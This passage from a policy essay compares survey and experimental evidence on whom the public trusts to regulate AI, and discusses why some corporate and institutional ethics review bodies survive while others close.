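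Many people distrust the government as well as companies. In Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Even so, when the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult US citizens in early 2026, 65% said the government had done too little.

Americans are more favourable to companies making rules together than to each making its own. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 53% wanted companies to create shared rules, almost as many as the 54% who wanted the government to make rules. Only 16% would let each company write its own. Asked about testing, 72% wanted independent experts to do it, 48% the government and 37% each company. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a June 2026 survey of 1,690 US adults, found 89% in favour of independent review before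 the most powerful systems are deployed. But 43% thought the industry's proposed regulations were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. People might therefore accept the rules of a joint body like the one Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning more readily if someone outside it did the checking.

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 US adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among the named options, partnerships between several countries and partnerships between government and business did best. With each extra point in how important respondents rated monitoring AI, the odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above" fell by about 9%, and the odds of choosing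 a multinational partnership rose by about 23%. However, the question was about who should run AI, and people might accept a company as an operator but not as its own reviewer, or the reverse.

### An experiment on who makes the rules

Poll questions cover one thing at a time, so they don't show how much people would give up to get the overseer they prefer. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed them, and whether they were national or international.

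If a feature made no difference, proposals with it would be chosen 50% of the time. Safety proposals did better than innovation proposals by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56% to 44%. Government proposals did better than those from technology firms by only about 3 points, or 51.5% to 48.5%. This slightly understates the preference, because both proposals had the same kind of author in about 43% of the pairs. When the authors differed, the government's proposal was chosen an estimated 53% of the time (solving 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57x = 0.515 for x), which is still a slight preference.

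Preferences also varied by country and subject. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Across all seven countries, there was no clear preference about AI in the workplace.

The small gap does not necessarily contradict the polls, because the two methods measure different things. People may distrust AI companies and still accept a company's rule if it promises safety. The proposals also stated their aims as facts, whereas in real life people who distrust a company may doubt that its rules are meant to make anyone safer.

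None of these surveys asked about a company's ethics board, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not include one in their experiment, so this research can't show whether such a board raises trust, or whether people would trust it more if it could refuse a project. A direct test would describe the same company and decision to everyone, and vary only whether a board had reviewed the decision, who had appointed and paid its members, and whether they had published their reasons. Publication might matter a good deal. Jamieson and McNutt write in *Safeguarding the Norms and Values of Science* that trust in science increases when scientists and journals honour its norms, which include disclosing conflicts of interest. But a board could win trust it did not deserve, so even if the test found that a board raised trust, that would not prove that its reviews worked.

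### Why some bodies lasted

The cases in the table fit fairly well with the idea that review bodies last longer when they have a fixed place in the workflow. Nearly all the bodies still running have a definite event that starts a review, such as a grant proposal, a flagged paper or a site visit. Google's external council had no set agenda, and Axon could decide when to honour its promise to consult. The interview studies suggest that a required step is more likely to survive a reorganisation than review that depends on personal relationships. Microsoft laid off a whole ethics team in 2023, but its engineers still had to get sensitive products through review. The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI is a partial exception, because it had a clear trigger and Microsoft reportedly bypassed it anyway.

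Control over money or publication explains why researchers comply with a review body better than it explains why the body survives. This control gave the NIH, Stanford's panel and NeurIPS their influence over researchers. But the NIH ended its committee's reviews while it was still paying for the research, and Microsoft's reviewers and INPO have lasted without controlling either money or publication.

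A sponsor in senior management seems to help an ethics body start but can also end it. Ahlawat's interviewees considered executives' support crucial, and one said that an ethics team's work "really can be wiped out overnight". Several had lost their jobs before the study or lost them soon after their interviews. Rick Smith founded Axon's board and then ignored it. Suleyman appointed DeepMind Health's reviewers, who could not delay Google's takeover of the division. A body is probably safer with several sponsors, as at Microsoft, where the president and chief technology officer jointly lead the council above the reviewers.

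Outside requirements have the best record of sustaining review over decades. They support the local biosafety committees, the brokers' regulator and the commercial medical boards. No law created INPO, but insurers and the federal regulator make it hard for a plant to leave. However, a requirement protects this kind of review more than it protects any particular body, as Coast's closure showed.

The explanations also overlap. Federal rules made biosafety committees part of the workflow, and control of grants gave institutions a reason to keep them there. The table's 20 rows are too few to separate these influences. Many of the AI bodies are too young to compare with the older ones. Stanford's panel has run for about six years, and the NIH's national committee was still at the height of its influence at that age.

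Survival is a poor measure of a review body's quality, because management has little reason to close one that never objects. Axon's outspoken board is gone, while its quieter replacement apparently still exists. A body that accepts most projects may still be doing its job. Stanford's panel supported every project in its first year, but some teams first had to answer its concerns. Closing doesn't always mean failure either. The NIH committee had less to do partly because the hazards turned out to be small.

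Finally, the table probably includes too many public failures, because the press is more likely to cover nine resignations than a reviewer who talks an engineer out of a bad feature. It may also make internal review look better than it is, because most public information about it comes from the companies, and a committee that closed quietly may have left no public record.
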